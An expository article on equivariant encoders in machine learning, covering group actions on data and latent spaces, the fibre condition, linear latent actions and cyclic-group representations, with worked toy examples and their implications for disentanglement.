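# Equivariance in learned encoders: group actions on data and latent spaces, and what they mean for disentanglement

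## Groups, actions and encoders

A function that turns images into short lists of numbers is equivariant to shifts if shifting the contents of an image changes its list by a fixed rule, given some conditions on the rule that are described below. For example, if a white disc in a small black image moves one step to the right, the new list can be calculated from the old list and the size of the step, without looking at the new image. Machine learning researchers care about this property most where the data have obvious symmetries, as images and molecules do.

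An encoder is a function f from the data space X to the latent space Z, nowadays nearly always a neural network. For an image x, the output f(x) is a list of numbers called the code of x, and the latent space is the set of possible codes. Many encoders come with a decoder, a second network that maps codes back to data. The two together form an autoencoder, and they are trained so that decoding an image's code gives back something close to the image. An encoder can be equivariant without a decoder, though a decoder is useful for checking how much information the codes have lost.

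### A disc on a grid that wraps round

Every definition can be checked by hand on a small example. The image is a grid of 5 by 5 cells, each with one brightness value, and at this resolution the disc is a single white cell. Columns are numbered 0 to 4 from the left and rows 0 to 4 from the bottom. The disc can be in any of 25 places, and (i, j) stands for the image with the disc in column i and row j. The grid wraps round, so a disc that moves off the right edge reappears at the left, and one that moves off the top reappears at the bottom. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) uses nearly the same toy world, but adds a colour that also wraps round.

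A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements to give an element of the same set. The rule has to be associative (brackets make no difference), one element has to be an identity that changes nothing, and every element needs an inverse that undoes it. The horizontal shifts of the disc form a group called the cyclic group C5. Its elements are the numbers 0 to 4, which count steps to the right. The rule is to add two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 5, because five steps return the disc to its starting position. Three steps followed by four are therefore the same as two, and the inverse of three steps is two steps.

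A general shift is a pair (a, b), meaning a steps right and b steps up. Pairs combine by adding each coordinate modulo 5, so (3, 1) and (4, 2) give (2, 3). A group built from independent factors in this way is called a direct product. This one is C5 × C5, which has 25 elements. Elements from different factors commute, so moving the disc right and then up puts it in the same place as moving it up and then right. Many groups can't be split into independent factors like this. For instance, quarter turns of a solid object about two different axes give different results in different orders.

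So far the group is only an addition table. It moves things once it has an action, which is a rule that takes a group element g and a point x of some space and returns a point g·x of the same space. The identity must leave every point alone, and applying h and then g must give the same result as applying the product gh. For the disc the rule is (a, b)·(i, j) = (i + a, j + b), with multiples of 5 dropped. (The 25 group elements and the 25 images carry matching labels but are different things: the element (2, 3) is a move and the image (2, 3) is a picture.)

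Distinguishing a group from its action is useful because one group can act on many spaces. *Geometric Deep Learning* (Bronstein et al., 2021) gives the example of the rigid motions of the plane, which act on points, on images, and on the spaces that a neural network learns. It also shows how an action on points determines an action on images. If x(u) is the brightness of image x at cell u, then moving the image by g gives (g·x)(u) = x(g⁻¹u). The inverse appears because the brightness at u after the move comes from the cell that g moves to u. For example, after a shift of one step to the right, column 3 shows what column 2 showed in the old image.

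The orbit of x is the set of all points that the group can reach from x, and the stabiliser of x is the set of group elements that leave x where it is. The disc's orbit is all 25 images and its stabiliser is the identity alone. A white stripe that fills a whole row stays the same under horizontal shifts, so its stabiliser has five elements and its orbit has five images. The all-black image is an orbit by itself, and its stabiliser is the entire group.

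Adding a grey disc to the data set gives 25 more images, which form a second orbit because shifting a white disc can't make it grey. Orbits give exact meanings to "content" and "pose", which people otherwise use loosely. An image's content is the orbit it lies on, and its pose is its position on that orbit.

A homomorphism is a map ρ from one group to another that preserves products, ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). For example, the map (a, b) → a, which drops the vertical part of a shift, is a homomorphism from C5 × C5 to C5. An action is also a homomorphism, from the group to the invertible maps of a space onto itself. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) define it this way in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*. When those invertible maps are matrices, the homomorphism is called a group representation, or equivalently a linear action.

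The disc has at least two useful group representations:

- **Pixel matrices.** Write the image as a column of 25 brightness values. A shift rearranges the entries, and a 25 by 25 permutation matrix carries out the rearrangement. (This one is the regular representation of the group.)
- **Rotation matrices.** Take a space of four dimensions and let the shift (a, b) rotate the first two coordinates by 72a degrees and the last two by 72b degrees. Five steps make a full turn, so the matrices respect the wrap. Each 2 by 2 rotation block is irreducible, meaning that it has no smaller real building blocks.

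### The equivariance equation

Suppose a group acts on the data space X and also on the latent space Z. The encoder f is equivariant when

f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every group element g and every input x.

The two dots are different actions. On the left g moves an image, and on the right it moves a code.

Mathematicians usually draw equivariance as a square. The image x is at the top left and the shifted image g·x is at the top right, with their codes f(x) and f(g·x) directly below them. The top edge is the action on images, the bottom edge is the action on codes, and the two vertical edges are the encoder. Equivariance means that both routes from x to the bottom right corner, across then down or down then across, arrive at the same code.

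Here is an encoder for which they do. Send the disc in column i and row j to the code

(cos 72i°, sin 72i°, cos 72j°, sin 72j°),

which is a pair of clock hands, one for the column and one for the row. Higgins and colleagues give the same construction in complex numbers. Let shifts act on codes through the rotation matrices above. Start with the disc at (3, 1), whose hands stand at 216° and 72°, and apply the shift (4, 2). Going across first, the disc moves to (2, 3), and its code has hands at 144° and 216°. Going down first, the column hand turns by 288° from 216°, which makes 504°, or 144° after a full turn, and the row hand turns by 144° from 72° to 216°. The codes agree.

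A simpler encoder outputs the pair (i, j). It is also equivariant if shifts act on codes by addition modulo 5. This is a valid action on the 25 codes in use, but no matrix can implement it, because every matrix sends the zero code to itself and a step to the right must send (0, 0) to (1, 0). A claim that an encoder is equivariant is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the latent action.

Invariance is the special case in which the latent action is trivial, meaning that every group element leaves every code unchanged. The equation then becomes f(g·x) = f(x). An encoder that adds up the brightness of all 25 cells is invariant to shifts. One that outputs only the column number is invariant to vertical shifts and non-trivially equivariant to horizontal ones. An encoder that returns the same code for every input satisfies the equation for any group, so equivariance alone does not show that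 a code is informative.

Bronstein and colleagues point out that signal-processing textbooks call a system "shift-invariant" when its output shifts along with its input, although this property is equivariance. A convolutional layer is equivariant to shifts. An image classifier's invariance typically comes from a pooling step near the end, which merges the values from all positions.

In machine learning, "representation" usually means an encoder or its output, while in algebra it means a homomorphism from a group into invertible matrices. Higgins and colleagues use both senses, distinguishing an "agent's representation" from a "group representation". From here on, "representation" has only the algebraic sense, and "code" means an encoder's output.

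### Why keep the pose

*Transforming Auto-encoders* (Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang, 2011) argued that convolutional networks were wrong to aim for invariance, even though an object's class does not depend on where it sits in the frame. Recognising whose face is in a picture depends on the precise spatial relation between parts such as the nose and the mouth, and a network that has discarded the position of each part cannot recover that relation. The paper proposed a network made of "capsules". Each capsule outputs the probability that its visual feature is present, which should be locally invariant, and pose numbers, which should be equivariant. During training, the network received an image and a desired shift (Δx, Δy), added the shift to each capsule's x and y outputs, and learned to draw the shifted image from the result. In a test with 30 capsules on handwritten digits, the x outputs changed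 by the right amount when the digit moved. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) argued more generally that a feature learner should discard as little information as is practical, because it is often hard to tell in advance which variations a later task will need.

### Learned and built-in equivariance

Training made a capsule's x output follow the image, although nothing in the capsule's wiring forces it to. The match broke down when a digit was already near the limit of the positions that a capsule could represent. This is learned equivariance, in which training makes the equation hold approximately on inputs like those in the training data.

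The alternative is to choose layers that satisfy the equation whatever their weights. Convolution is the standard example. On the 5 by 5 grid, let each output cell be a weighted sum of the matching input cell and its neighbours, with the same weights everywhere and neighbours that wrap round the edges. Shifting the input then shifts the output, whether the weights are trained or random, and a stack of such layers has the same property. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) extended the idea from shifts to groups that also contain rotations and reflections. Shahverdi and colleagues call building a network this way, layer by layer, the default paradigm of the field. The guarantee covers only the action that the designer built in. If the convolution pads the border with zeros, as many do, instead of wrapping round, the equation fails near the edge.

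The usual way to encourage equivariance without building it in is data augmentation, which means training on transformed copies of the data. It helps, but it does not guarantee anything. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, compared networks on clouds of points in the plane, using an error score that is zero for an exactly equivariant network whose latent action preserves lengths. (A score of zero does not prove equivariance, though a score above zero rules it out for such actions.)

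| Network | Error score |
|---|---|
| Equivariant by construction | 0.000 |
| Ordinary, trained with augmentation | 0.009 |
| Ordinary, trained without augmentation | 0.042 |
| Ordinary, untrained | 0.460 |

Ordinary training had already removed most of the error here, and augmentation cut the remainder about fivefold without eliminating it. Augmentation also made the final layer more equivariant in most of the six kinds of task tested. Colouring greyscale images was an exception, probably because it relies more on texture than on position. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, used a different score, on which higher is better. Augmentation raised that score from about 0.45 to about 0.62 in the deeper layers of an image classifier, which is still far from exact equivariance.

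Whether the shortfall matters in practice is less settled. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) reports a task on which an equivariant model reached a target that training with augmentation did not reach, except in the smallest settings. Running the augmented network on every transformed copy of a test input and averaging the outputs closed the gap. This is nearly true by definition, since the equivariant model was itself an ordinary network with the same averaging.

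Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared equivariant and ordinary transformers on a problem about interacting rigid bodies. The ordinary networks needed more examples, but data augmentation closed that gap given enough passes through the data. The equivariant networks still did better at every compute budget they tried. Schlesinger and colleagues cite other work, including the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold 3, as evidence that ordinary networks can do better with the same compute when they learn the symmetry from transformed inputs. Both findings may well be right because the tasks differ, and neither gives a general reason to prefer one approach.

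### Disentanglement before groups

Before they used groups to define disentanglement, researchers called a code disentangled if each latent coordinate responded to a single factor of variation in the data and hardly at all to the others. For the disc, such a code has one coordinate for the column and one for the row.

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) tests a case very close to the disc example, a blurred blob at varying positions on a black canvas. It compares two variational autoencoders. In this type of model, the encoder maps each input to a probability distribution over codes, and training penalises distributions that differ from a standard bell curve. With the ordinary penalty, the network spread the two position factors over four latent coordinates. With a penalty 150 times as heavy, it used two, and small steps along either of them moved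 the blob slightly.

Higgins and colleagues later trained a model of this family on their coloured grid world and got roughly one coordinate each for column, row and colour, much like the crude (i, j) encoder above. Those codes lost the wrap, so the two ends of the grid, which are neighbours in the data, ended up far apart in the latent space. The clock-hand code keeps the wrap and has a linear action, but it fails the one-coordinate-per-factor test because each position takes up two coordinates. Higgins and colleagues' definition requires a separate subspace, of any dimension, for each factor of the group, so the clock-hand code satisfies it.

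## Defining the action on the data and checking that the latent space inherits it

The clock-hand encoder worked because shifts act exactly on images of the disc and its codes have a matching action. With other data or another encoder, either condition can fail. The data should be checked before training, since no encoder can be equivariant to an action that the data do not have.

A proposed action is a recipe that gives g·x for every group element g and every input x. It has to pass two tests, which are the identity and composition rules in the definition of an action. (Group elements are g and k from here on, because h will stand for an encoder.)

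### Shifting and rotating pixels

Shifts that wrap around pass both tests exactly, because each shift only rearranges the pixels, and two rearrangements in a row make another rearrangement. Mirror flips and quarter turns of a square image pass for the same reason. Shifts fail without the wrap because a step right pushes a disc in the last column off the edge, and a step left then leaves a black column where the disc was. The two steps together are therefore not the identity.

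Rotations by 36° are harder. Ten of them make a full turn, so the group ought to be C10. On the same 5 by 5 grid, with positions measured from the central cell, an anticlockwise turn of 36° moves a single white cell at (1, 0) to (0.81, 0.59), which lies between cells. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, met the same problem when they moved a network's features around a grid. They name two remedies, rounding to the nearest cell and sharing the value among the four nearest cells (bilinear interpolation).

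Neither remedy gives a group action here. With rounding, each cell of the new image copies the old cell nearest to the point it came from. Each turn then moves the white cell one place round the ring of eight cells surrounding the centre, which is 45° instead of 36°. Ten turns take it once round the ring and two places further, so it ends up directly above the centre instead of back at the right. With interpolation, one turn replaces the white cell with three grey ones, which have 47%, 33% and 11% of its brightness. Further turns can't restore the white cell, because an average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it.

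A single rotation degrades a large, smooth image only slightly, and many people treat such rotations as a group action anyway. This is reasonable as long as they remember that the equivariance equation can then hold only approximately. *Transformation Properties of Learned Visual Representations* (Cohen and Welling, 2014) lists some properties that can be lost when the composition law fails. For example, two half turns about the same axis might not cancel, and two translations might not commute.

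Drawing the object separately at each of the ten angles avoids the problem. If the ten pictures all differ, each one corresponds to a single angle, so "add 36° to the angle" is an exact action on the pictures, even though no resampling formula turns one picture into the next.

### What an image leaves out

Higgins and colleagues build their definition of disentanglement on this arrangement. They start from a set W of world states, such as the angles of an object. An observation map b sends each state to an image in X, and an encoder h sends the image to a code in Z. The composite f(w) = h(b(w)) maps states to codes, and the equivariance equation becomes f(g·w) = g·f(w). They assume that the group acts on W, but whether it also acts on X is a separate question.

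Rotations of a solid object in front of a camera usually do not define an action on its images. Suppose that two mugs look identical from the front, but one has a crack at the back. After half a turn their images differ, so the front image alone does not determine the image after the turn. Cohen and Welling ruled out an action of three-dimensional motions on images because a motion can bring entirely new structures into view. They add that even a tiny motion can reveal an arbitrarily bright structure, so a small movement of the object does not guarantee a small change in the image. *Equivariant Single View Pose Prediction Via Induced and Restricted Representations* (2023) likewise states that, of the group SO(3) of all rotations in space, only the subgroup SO(2) of rotations within the image plane acts on images.

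The problem can arise without hidden cracks. Suppose a wheel of radius 1 has one dot on its rim, and a camera views it edge-on, recording only the dot's horizontal position. The camera records 0.5 whether the dot is at 60° or 300°. If the wheel turns by 30°, a dot at 60° moves to 90° and its image becomes 0, while a dot at 300° moves to 330° and its image becomes 0.87. The result of a 30° turn therefore can't be determined from the image 0.5 alone.

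Legendre, Dao Duc and Miolane (2022), in *Defining an action of SO(d)-rotations on images generated by projections*, studied images that add up an object's density along parallel lines, as in cryo-electron microscopy, where biologists photograph many copies of a molecule in unknown orientations. They showed that rotations act on an object's images exactly when any two orientations that share an image still share one after any further rotation is applied to both. A uniform ball satisfies this condition because all its images are the same, and so does any object whose orientations all have different images.

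Legendre and colleagues then trained variational autoencoders whose codes were rotation angles, using 2,000 one-dimensional images of each of three flat shapes. For a shape of three points that met the condition, the encoder recovered the true angle, up to a mirror reflection. For a similar shape that broke the condition, and for a photograph with approximate symmetry, the encoder confused orientations on either side of 180°. Three shapes are a small sample, but the condition predicts this kind of confusion. They expect trouble with real molecules, which are often symmetric, and suggest studying whether low resolution can cause the same failure in an object that meets the condition in theory.

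Dang-Nhu, Annabi and Argentieri (2026), in *Disentangled Representation Learning Through Unsupervised Symmetry Group Discovery*, prove a more general limit. They call two world states interaction equivalent if the states look the same now and continue to look the same after every transformation in the group. Two rooms that differ only in the contents of a safe that no transformation opens are interaction equivalent, and nothing is lost by counting them as one state. The two mugs are not, since half a turn tells them apart. The theorem says that if an injective encoder h gives a disentangled code, then b must be injective once equivalent states count as one. ("Injective" means that different inputs always have different outputs.)

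The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that w and v share an image, b(w) = b(v), but are not equivalent. Then some g separates them, so b(g·w) ≠ b(g·v).
2. Since h is injective, the codes of these two images differ, so f(g·w) ≠ f(g·v).
3. By equivariance, f(g·w) = g·f(w) and f(g·v) = g·f(v).
4. But w and v share an image, so f(w) = f(v), and the two codes in step 3 are equal. This contradicts step 2.

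These steps don't rely on disentanglement, so the limit applies to every equivariant encoder that keeps all the information in the image. Dang-Nhu and colleagues call it a strong limitation because every feature to be disentangled must always be visible.

*Disentangling Autoencoders (DAE)* (Cha and Thiyagalingam, 2022) correctly proves that f is equivariant whenever b and h both are, but it also says that one can assume b to be equivariant "without loss of generality". An equivariant b requires a group action on images, and the dot-on-the-wheel example has none, so this assumption considerably limits the result's generality.

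If the data fail the check, the designer still has several options. One is to use a smaller group, such as the group of half turns, which acts on the images because a half turn of the wheel sends the image c to −c whichever state the dot was in. Another is to collect more observations. A second camera that recorded the dot's height would make b injective, and Higgins and colleagues suggest that an agent can often achieve this by moving around and looking again. The designer can also let the encoder discard more information, because the theorem covers only injective encoders. An encoder that outputs only the object's identity is invariant to rotation, provided the object is recognisable from every side.

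Cohen and Welling's model has one latent vector for each object and one rotation for each view. The rotation acts linearly on the latent vector, and a network then generates the view from the result. The group never has to act on images, but the latent vector has to be inferred, preferably from several views, instead of computed as a function of one image.

### Transformations without an inverse

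Some transformations fail the group axioms, however good the camera is, because they can't be undone. For example, blurring an image destroys detail, and an agent can't restore food it has eaten. Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023), in *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, studied worlds made of separate states that an agent moves between by taking actions. Two sequences of actions count as the same transformation if they lead to the same place from every starting state. The transformations then form a group acting on the world states exactly when every action is possible in every state and has a single inverse that undoes it from every state.

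An inverse must be a single action that undoes a move from every starting point. The basic example is a 2 by 2 grid that wraps round, in which an agent moves up, down, left or right. These moves generate four distinct transformations, which form a group. Suppose instead that a wall separates two neighbouring cells of one row, and that a blocked move leaves the agent where it is. Moving right from the left-hand cell then does nothing, and moving right from the right-hand cell wraps round to the left-hand one, so both moves end in the same cell. The agent can get back to where it started in either case, but no single action does this for both, so "move right" has no inverse.

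That one wall raises the number of distinct transformations from 4 to 26 if blocked moves do nothing, and to 59 if the designer forbids them. In a world where the agent can eat one item of food, forbidding impossible bites instead lowers the number, from 64 to 20. The algebra therefore depends partly on how the designer describes the world.

Equivariance can also be defined for transformations that lack inverses. A set of transformations with an identity and an associative rule for combining them is a monoid, and Dean and colleagues show that the equivariance equation keeps its form for monoids: f(a·w) = a·f(w) for every action a. Where some actions are undefined in some states, they replace the equation with a collection of similar ones. Their paper is purely formal and trains no encoder. Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, measures trained networks and treats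 invertible and non-invertible transformations together. Rotations of hue round the colour circle form a group, while blurs by heat diffusion do not, although blurring for time s and then for time t has the same effect as blurring once for time s + t.

When some transformations have no inverse, the latent maps no longer have to be invertible. Orbits no longer divide the data into separate classes, because one state can be reachable from another but not the reverse, so the definitions of pose and content no longer work. Most of the theory of group representations also needs inverses. If the invertible transformations in a problem form a group, it is often simplest to require equivariance only to those and treat the rest separately.

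### When the codes inherit an action

Suppose now that the group does act on X, and let f be any encoder from X to Z. A matching action on the set of codes exists exactly when

f(x) = f(y) implies f(g·x) = f(g·y), for every g and all inputs x and y.

Sun calls this the fibre condition, where a fibre is the set of all inputs that share a code. If two inputs share a code, they must still share one after any transformation is applied to both. Legendre and colleagues state the same condition for a projection instead of an encoder.

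The condition is necessary because if a latent action exists and f(x) = f(y), then f(g·x) = g·f(x) = g·f(y) = f(g·y).

The fibre condition is sufficient because it lets us define the latent action on codes by g·f(x) = f(g·x). If two inputs x and y share a code, the condition guarantees that f(g·x) = f(g·y), so the action is well defined. The encoder is then equivariant by construction, and no other action on codes would make it so.

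The group laws now follow without further assumptions. For the identity e, e·f(x) = f(e·x) = f(x). For a product,

g·(k·f(x)) = g·f(k·x) = f(g·(k·x)) = f((gk)·x) = (gk)·f(x).

If ρ(g) is the map that g induces on codes, this says that ρ(gk) = ρ(g)ρ(k), which is the homomorphism law. Sun draws the useful consequence that an exact latent action cannot exist and yet fail to compose. When someone fits a separate latent map for each transformation and finds that the maps do not compose, the discrepancy is a property of the fit. (How to measure it is a matter for the section on testing.)

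It is enough to check the fibre condition on a few transformations that generate the rest. If merged inputs stay merged under both g and k, they stay merged under gk. For the disc, this means checking only two of the 25 shifts, one step right and one step up. The proof does not use inverses, so it also covers monoids.

Higgins and colleagues note that the group's action on codes in Z that no input produces doesn't matter, and one can always define it to leave those points fixed. The resulting action on the whole latent space may well be discontinuous, though, which becomes a problem if a decoder or a later network has to use points between the codes that inputs produce.

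### Four pixels and three encoders

A ring of four pixels gives a small example of the condition. An image is a list (x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃), and a shift moves each value one place to the right and the last value to the front, giving (x₃, x₀, x₁, x₂). Four shifts restore the original image, so the shifts form the cyclic group C4. We can check the condition for three encoders.

- **The first pixel**, f(x) = x₀. The images (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1) both have code 1. After one shift they are (0, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), with codes 0 and 1. The fibre condition fails, so no latent action exists, linear or otherwise.
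- **The sum**, f(x) = x₀ + x₁ + x₂ + x₃. A shift doesn't change the sum, so equal sums stay equal. The latent action is trivial and the encoder is invariant.
- **The first Fourier coefficient**, f(x) = x₀ − ix₁ − x₂ + ix₃, where i is the square root of −1. Substituting the shifted image gives x₃ − ix₀ − x₁ + ix₂, which is −i times the original code. Each shift multiplies the code by −i. If the code is a point in the plane, this is a quarter turn clockwise.

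| Encoder | Code of (3, 1, 0, 2) | Code after one shift | Latent action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 3 | 2 | none |
| Sum | 6 | 6 | trivial |
| First Fourier coefficient | 3 + i | 1 − 3i | multiply by −i |

All three encoders discard information, but only the first-pixel encoder discards information needed to compute the code after a shift. The new first pixel is the old last one, which the code does not record. This failing is separate from how well the code suits a particular task, since the same code is perfect for reporting the brightness of the first pixel. Sun gives a smaller example of the same failing, an encoder that keeps only u from a pair (u, v) when the transformation swaps u and v.

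For linear encoders, Sun works out the cost. Split the input into the part u that the encoder keeps and the part v that it discards, and write the kept part after the transformation as Au + Cv. The term Cv is the discarded information that comes back. Assume that the encoder preserves lengths on the part it keeps, and that the inputs vary equally and independently in all directions. The best possible latent matrix then has a relative error of

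κ / √(1 + κ²), where κ = ‖C‖ / ‖A − I‖.

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and "relative" means as a fraction of how far the codes typically move. For the first-pixel encoder, A is 0 and C has a single entry of 1, so κ is 1 and the best matrix leaves an error of about 71%. For the Fourier coefficient, C and the error are both zero, although the encoder reduces four numbers to two.

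In an experiment on trained linear encoders, κ predicted the quality of the latent map much better (rank correlation −0.97) than the number of dimensions kept did (0.50). The formula did not transfer to pretrained vision networks, where it overestimated the score by 0.40 to 0.65 (a perfect score is 1). Sun attributes this to inputs that vary far more in some directions than in others, so the formula explains the mechanism better than it predicts errors in real networks.

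The fibre condition can be tested on such networks without fitting a latent map. Sun took four frozen vision networks and counted two outputs as equal if they were closer together than 99% of random pairs. Of the pairs that were equal at the start, 25% to 46% were still equal after a change of hue and 58% to 82% after a blur, compared with 1% expected by chance. The condition therefore held much more often than chance would predict, but it failed for most pairs under hue changes. The higher figures for blur are weaker evidence than they appear, because blurring makes images more alike.

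A small design choice in the encoder can also make an exact action on the data only approximate on the codes. Lenc and Vedaldi give the example of HOG, a hand-designed image encoder that counts edges by direction in each part of the picture. Flipping the image rearranges the counts exactly, but a quarter turn does so only approximately, because most versions sort the directions into nine bins that a quarter turn does not map onto one another.

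### Linear latent actions

Many designs need a linear latent action, in which a matrix A_g carries out each transformation:

f(g·x) = A_g f(x) for every x.

The codes may not fill the latent space, and outside the space they span the equation says nothing about the matrices. Let V be the span of the codes, meaning the set of all their weighted sums. Each A_g sends codes to codes, so it maps V into itself. On any code,

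A_g A_k f(x) = f((gk)·x) = A_gk f(x).

Two matrices that agree on every code also agree on weighted sums of codes, so A_g A_k = A_gk on all of V. Likewise, the matrix for the identity element leaves V unchanged, so the matrix for g⁻¹ is the inverse of A_g on V. The matrices restricted to V therefore form a group representation. Dang-Nhu and colleagues make the same restriction in their proof that a trained model has a linear latent action. This argument does not extend to the whole of Z, because the data do not constrain the matrices outside V.

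Linearity asks for more than the fibre condition does. If some weighted sum of codes is zero, it must still be zero after a transformation of the inputs:

c₁f(x₁) + … + cₙf(xₙ) = 0 implies c₁f(g·x₁) + … + cₙf(g·xₙ) = 0.

For the latent action to be linear, any weighted sum of codes that equals zero must still equal zero after g transforms every input in the sum. The fibre condition is the special case f(x) − f(y) = 0. When the full condition holds, A_g can be defined on a weighted sum of codes by transforming each input, and the result doesn't depend on which inputs and weights are used to write the sum. The encoder that outputs the disc's column and row numbers, (i, j), meets the fibre condition but not the full one, so no matrix can implement its latent action.

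Sun proves that if the encoder and the data action are both linear, a linear latent action exists exactly when every transformation maps the encoder's kernel (the set of inputs whose code is zero) into itself. The first-pixel encoder fails this condition. Its kernel contains (0, 0, 0, 1), but a shift turns that image into (1, 0, 0, 0), which is outside the kernel.

### Symmetric inputs

An input's symmetries also constrain its code. If g leaves x unchanged, then g·f(x) = f(g·x) = f(x), so g leaves the code f(x) unchanged too. The stabiliser of x must therefore lie inside the stabiliser of f(x).

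With the Fourier coefficient, for example, two shifts multiply a code by (−i)² = −1 but leave the image (1, 0, 1, 0) unchanged. The image's code must therefore equal minus itself, so it must be zero. The formula gives the same result, 1 − 1 = 0. Sun's example from colour is grey, which has no hue. Every rotation of the colour circle leaves a grey object grey, so its code cannot point in any hue direction.

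The condition can rule out a latent space altogether. Horizontal shifts don't change a white stripe that fills a whole row of the grid, so the column hand in its code must stay the same when turned by 72°, which is only possible if the hand has length zero. An encoder whose column hand always has length 1 therefore can't be equivariant on a data set that includes the stripe, however long it is trained. Such inputs are worth looking for before training.

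On a single orbit, the stabiliser condition is enough to guarantee that an equivariant map exists. Given an action on Z, let x be an input and z any point whose stabiliser contains the stabiliser of x, and define f(g·x) = g·z. If g·x = k·x, then k⁻¹g fixes x and therefore z, so g·z = k·z. Hence f is well defined, and it is equivariant. The encoder's value at one input determines its value on the whole orbit. The encoder sends distinct inputs on the orbit to distinct points only if x and z have the same stabiliser. Otherwise, it sends some distinct inputs to the same point.

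### Satisfying the equation for free

If the designer places no restriction on the latent action, two very different kinds of encoder are equivariant automatically.

Every injective encoder is. It merges no inputs, so the fibre condition holds trivially, and the latent action is

g·z = f(g·f⁻¹(z)).

The action on the latent space takes a code z, finds the input that has that code, transforms the input, and encodes the result. Cha and Thiyagalingam write the same rule for an autoencoder as decode, transform, encode. The rule works for any data action and any code. If the 25 images of the disc are numbered at random, the numbering is equivariant under the permutations that the rule produces from the action on the images. But those permutations are as hard to learn as the numbering, and knowing one image's code doesn't help to predict another's. Lenc and Vedaldi conclude that the structure of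 the latent map matters as well as its existence, and they ask for a simple one, such as a linear map.

Every constant encoder is also equivariant under the trivial action. It even satisfies the original definition of disentanglement, so Dang-Nhu and colleagues explicitly require h to be injective, a condition they regard as implicit in earlier work.

An encoder that keeps all the information in the data is equivariant under some latent action, and so is an encoder that keeps none. An equivariance claim is therefore informative only if it specifies which latent actions are allowed and how much information the code keeps.

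Fixing the latent action in advance severely restricts the encoder. There are 25!, or about 1.6 × 10²⁵, ways to assign 25 codes to the 25 images of the disc, one code each, and every one is equivariant under some latent action. If the codes are the 25 settings of the clock hands and each shift must turn the hands by fixed multiples of 72°, only 25 assignments remain, because the code of a single image determines all the others.

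*Properties from Mechanisms* (2021) generalizes this count. Suppose two invertible encoders are equivariant under the same latent map m. The function that converts one encoder's codes into the other's must then commute with m, meaning that converting and then applying m gives the same result as applying m and then converting. Every invertible function commutes with the identity, so the encoder is essentially unconstrained if m is the identity, but any other m rules out some of these functions.

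Requiring only that the latent action be linear is a weak constraint if the latent space is large. If the 25 codes of the disc are linearly independent, which is possible in 25 or more dimensions, some matrix sends each code to the code of the shifted image, whatever the codes are. *Algebraic Priors for Approximately Equivariant Networks* (2025) proves a similar result for finite groups. If the latent space has at least as many dimensions as the group has elements, and the theorem's conditions hold, the span of the codes carries a copy of the regular representation with probability 1.

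Linearity is a real constraint when one matrix has to work for many orbits or when the latent space is small, which is why Lenc and Vedaldi require the same map to work for every image. Adding the grey disc to the data set gives 50 codes, which can't all be linearly independent in 25 dimensions, so the matrices have to preserve the linear relations among them. The same is true of the clock-hand code, which has only four dimensions for its 25 images.

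## Choosing a linear action on the latent space

The matrices of a linear latent action multiply in the same way as the transformations combine, so the matrix for one step of a cyclic group determines the matrices for all the other steps. Every linear action of a finite group is a combination of building blocks from a finite set, the group's irreducible representations.

Making the action linear requires extra dimensions. The disc's column and row numbers fit in two coordinates, but the clock-hand code needs four, and some groups need far more.

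### The blocks of a cyclic group

Let A be the matrix for one step of the cyclic group C_N. After N steps everything is back where it started, so Aᴺ is the identity matrix. If the latent space has one complex dimension, A is just a number whose Nth power is 1, which leaves the choices

e^(2πik/N), for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1.

The number k is called the frequency. Larger matrices add nothing new over the complex numbers, because any matrix A with Aᴺ = I is diagonal in suitable coordinates, and each diagonal entry is one of these N numbers.

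Most networks output real codes. Multiplying a complex number by e^(iθ) rotates the plane by θ, so in real coordinates frequency k becomes a 2 by 2 rotation block with an angle of 360k/N degrees. Frequencies k and N − k give the same block up to a mirror flip of the plane, so only the frequencies up to N/2 are needed. Frequency 0 takes one dimension instead of two because it leaves its coordinate fixed. For even N, frequency N/2 also takes one dimension, and it changes its coordinate's sign at every step. C4 and C5 therefore have three real blocks each. The blocks for C5 are a fixed coordinate, a rotation by 72° and a rotation by 144°. For a direct product, the blocks are tensor products of the factors' blocks, as *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (2025) notes.

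Cohen and Welling applied this catalogue to learning visual codes. Their paper *Learning the Irreducible Representations of Commutative Lie Groups* (2014) dealt with groups whose elements commute, where the real blocks are rotations of a plane. Their later work, which the previous section drew on, extended the idea to rotations in space, which don't commute. In that work, they argued for first imposing good transformation properties on the latent space and then learning a map from the data into it.

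### Frequencies that merge codes

Not every frequency keeps the poses apart. Suppose that C4 moves an object round four positions, and that position 0 has code 1. The code of every other position follows from the latent action:

| Position | Code at frequency 1 | Code at frequency 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | i | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | −i | −1 |

Frequency 2 gives a perfectly equivariant encoder, but it sends four positions to two codes, so no decoder can distinguish position 0 from position 2. In general, frequency k produces N/gcd(k, N) different codes, where gcd is the greatest common divisor. Assuming the code is non-zero in every block, several blocks together give all N positions different codes exactly when no whole number above 1 divides N and every frequency. In C6, for instance, frequency 2 gives three codes and frequency 3 gives two, but together they give six.

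When N is prime, any single non-zero frequency gives N distinct codes. For C5, frequencies 1 and 2 both do this, but they are different linear actions because no change of coordinates turns a rotation by 72° into a rotation by 144°.

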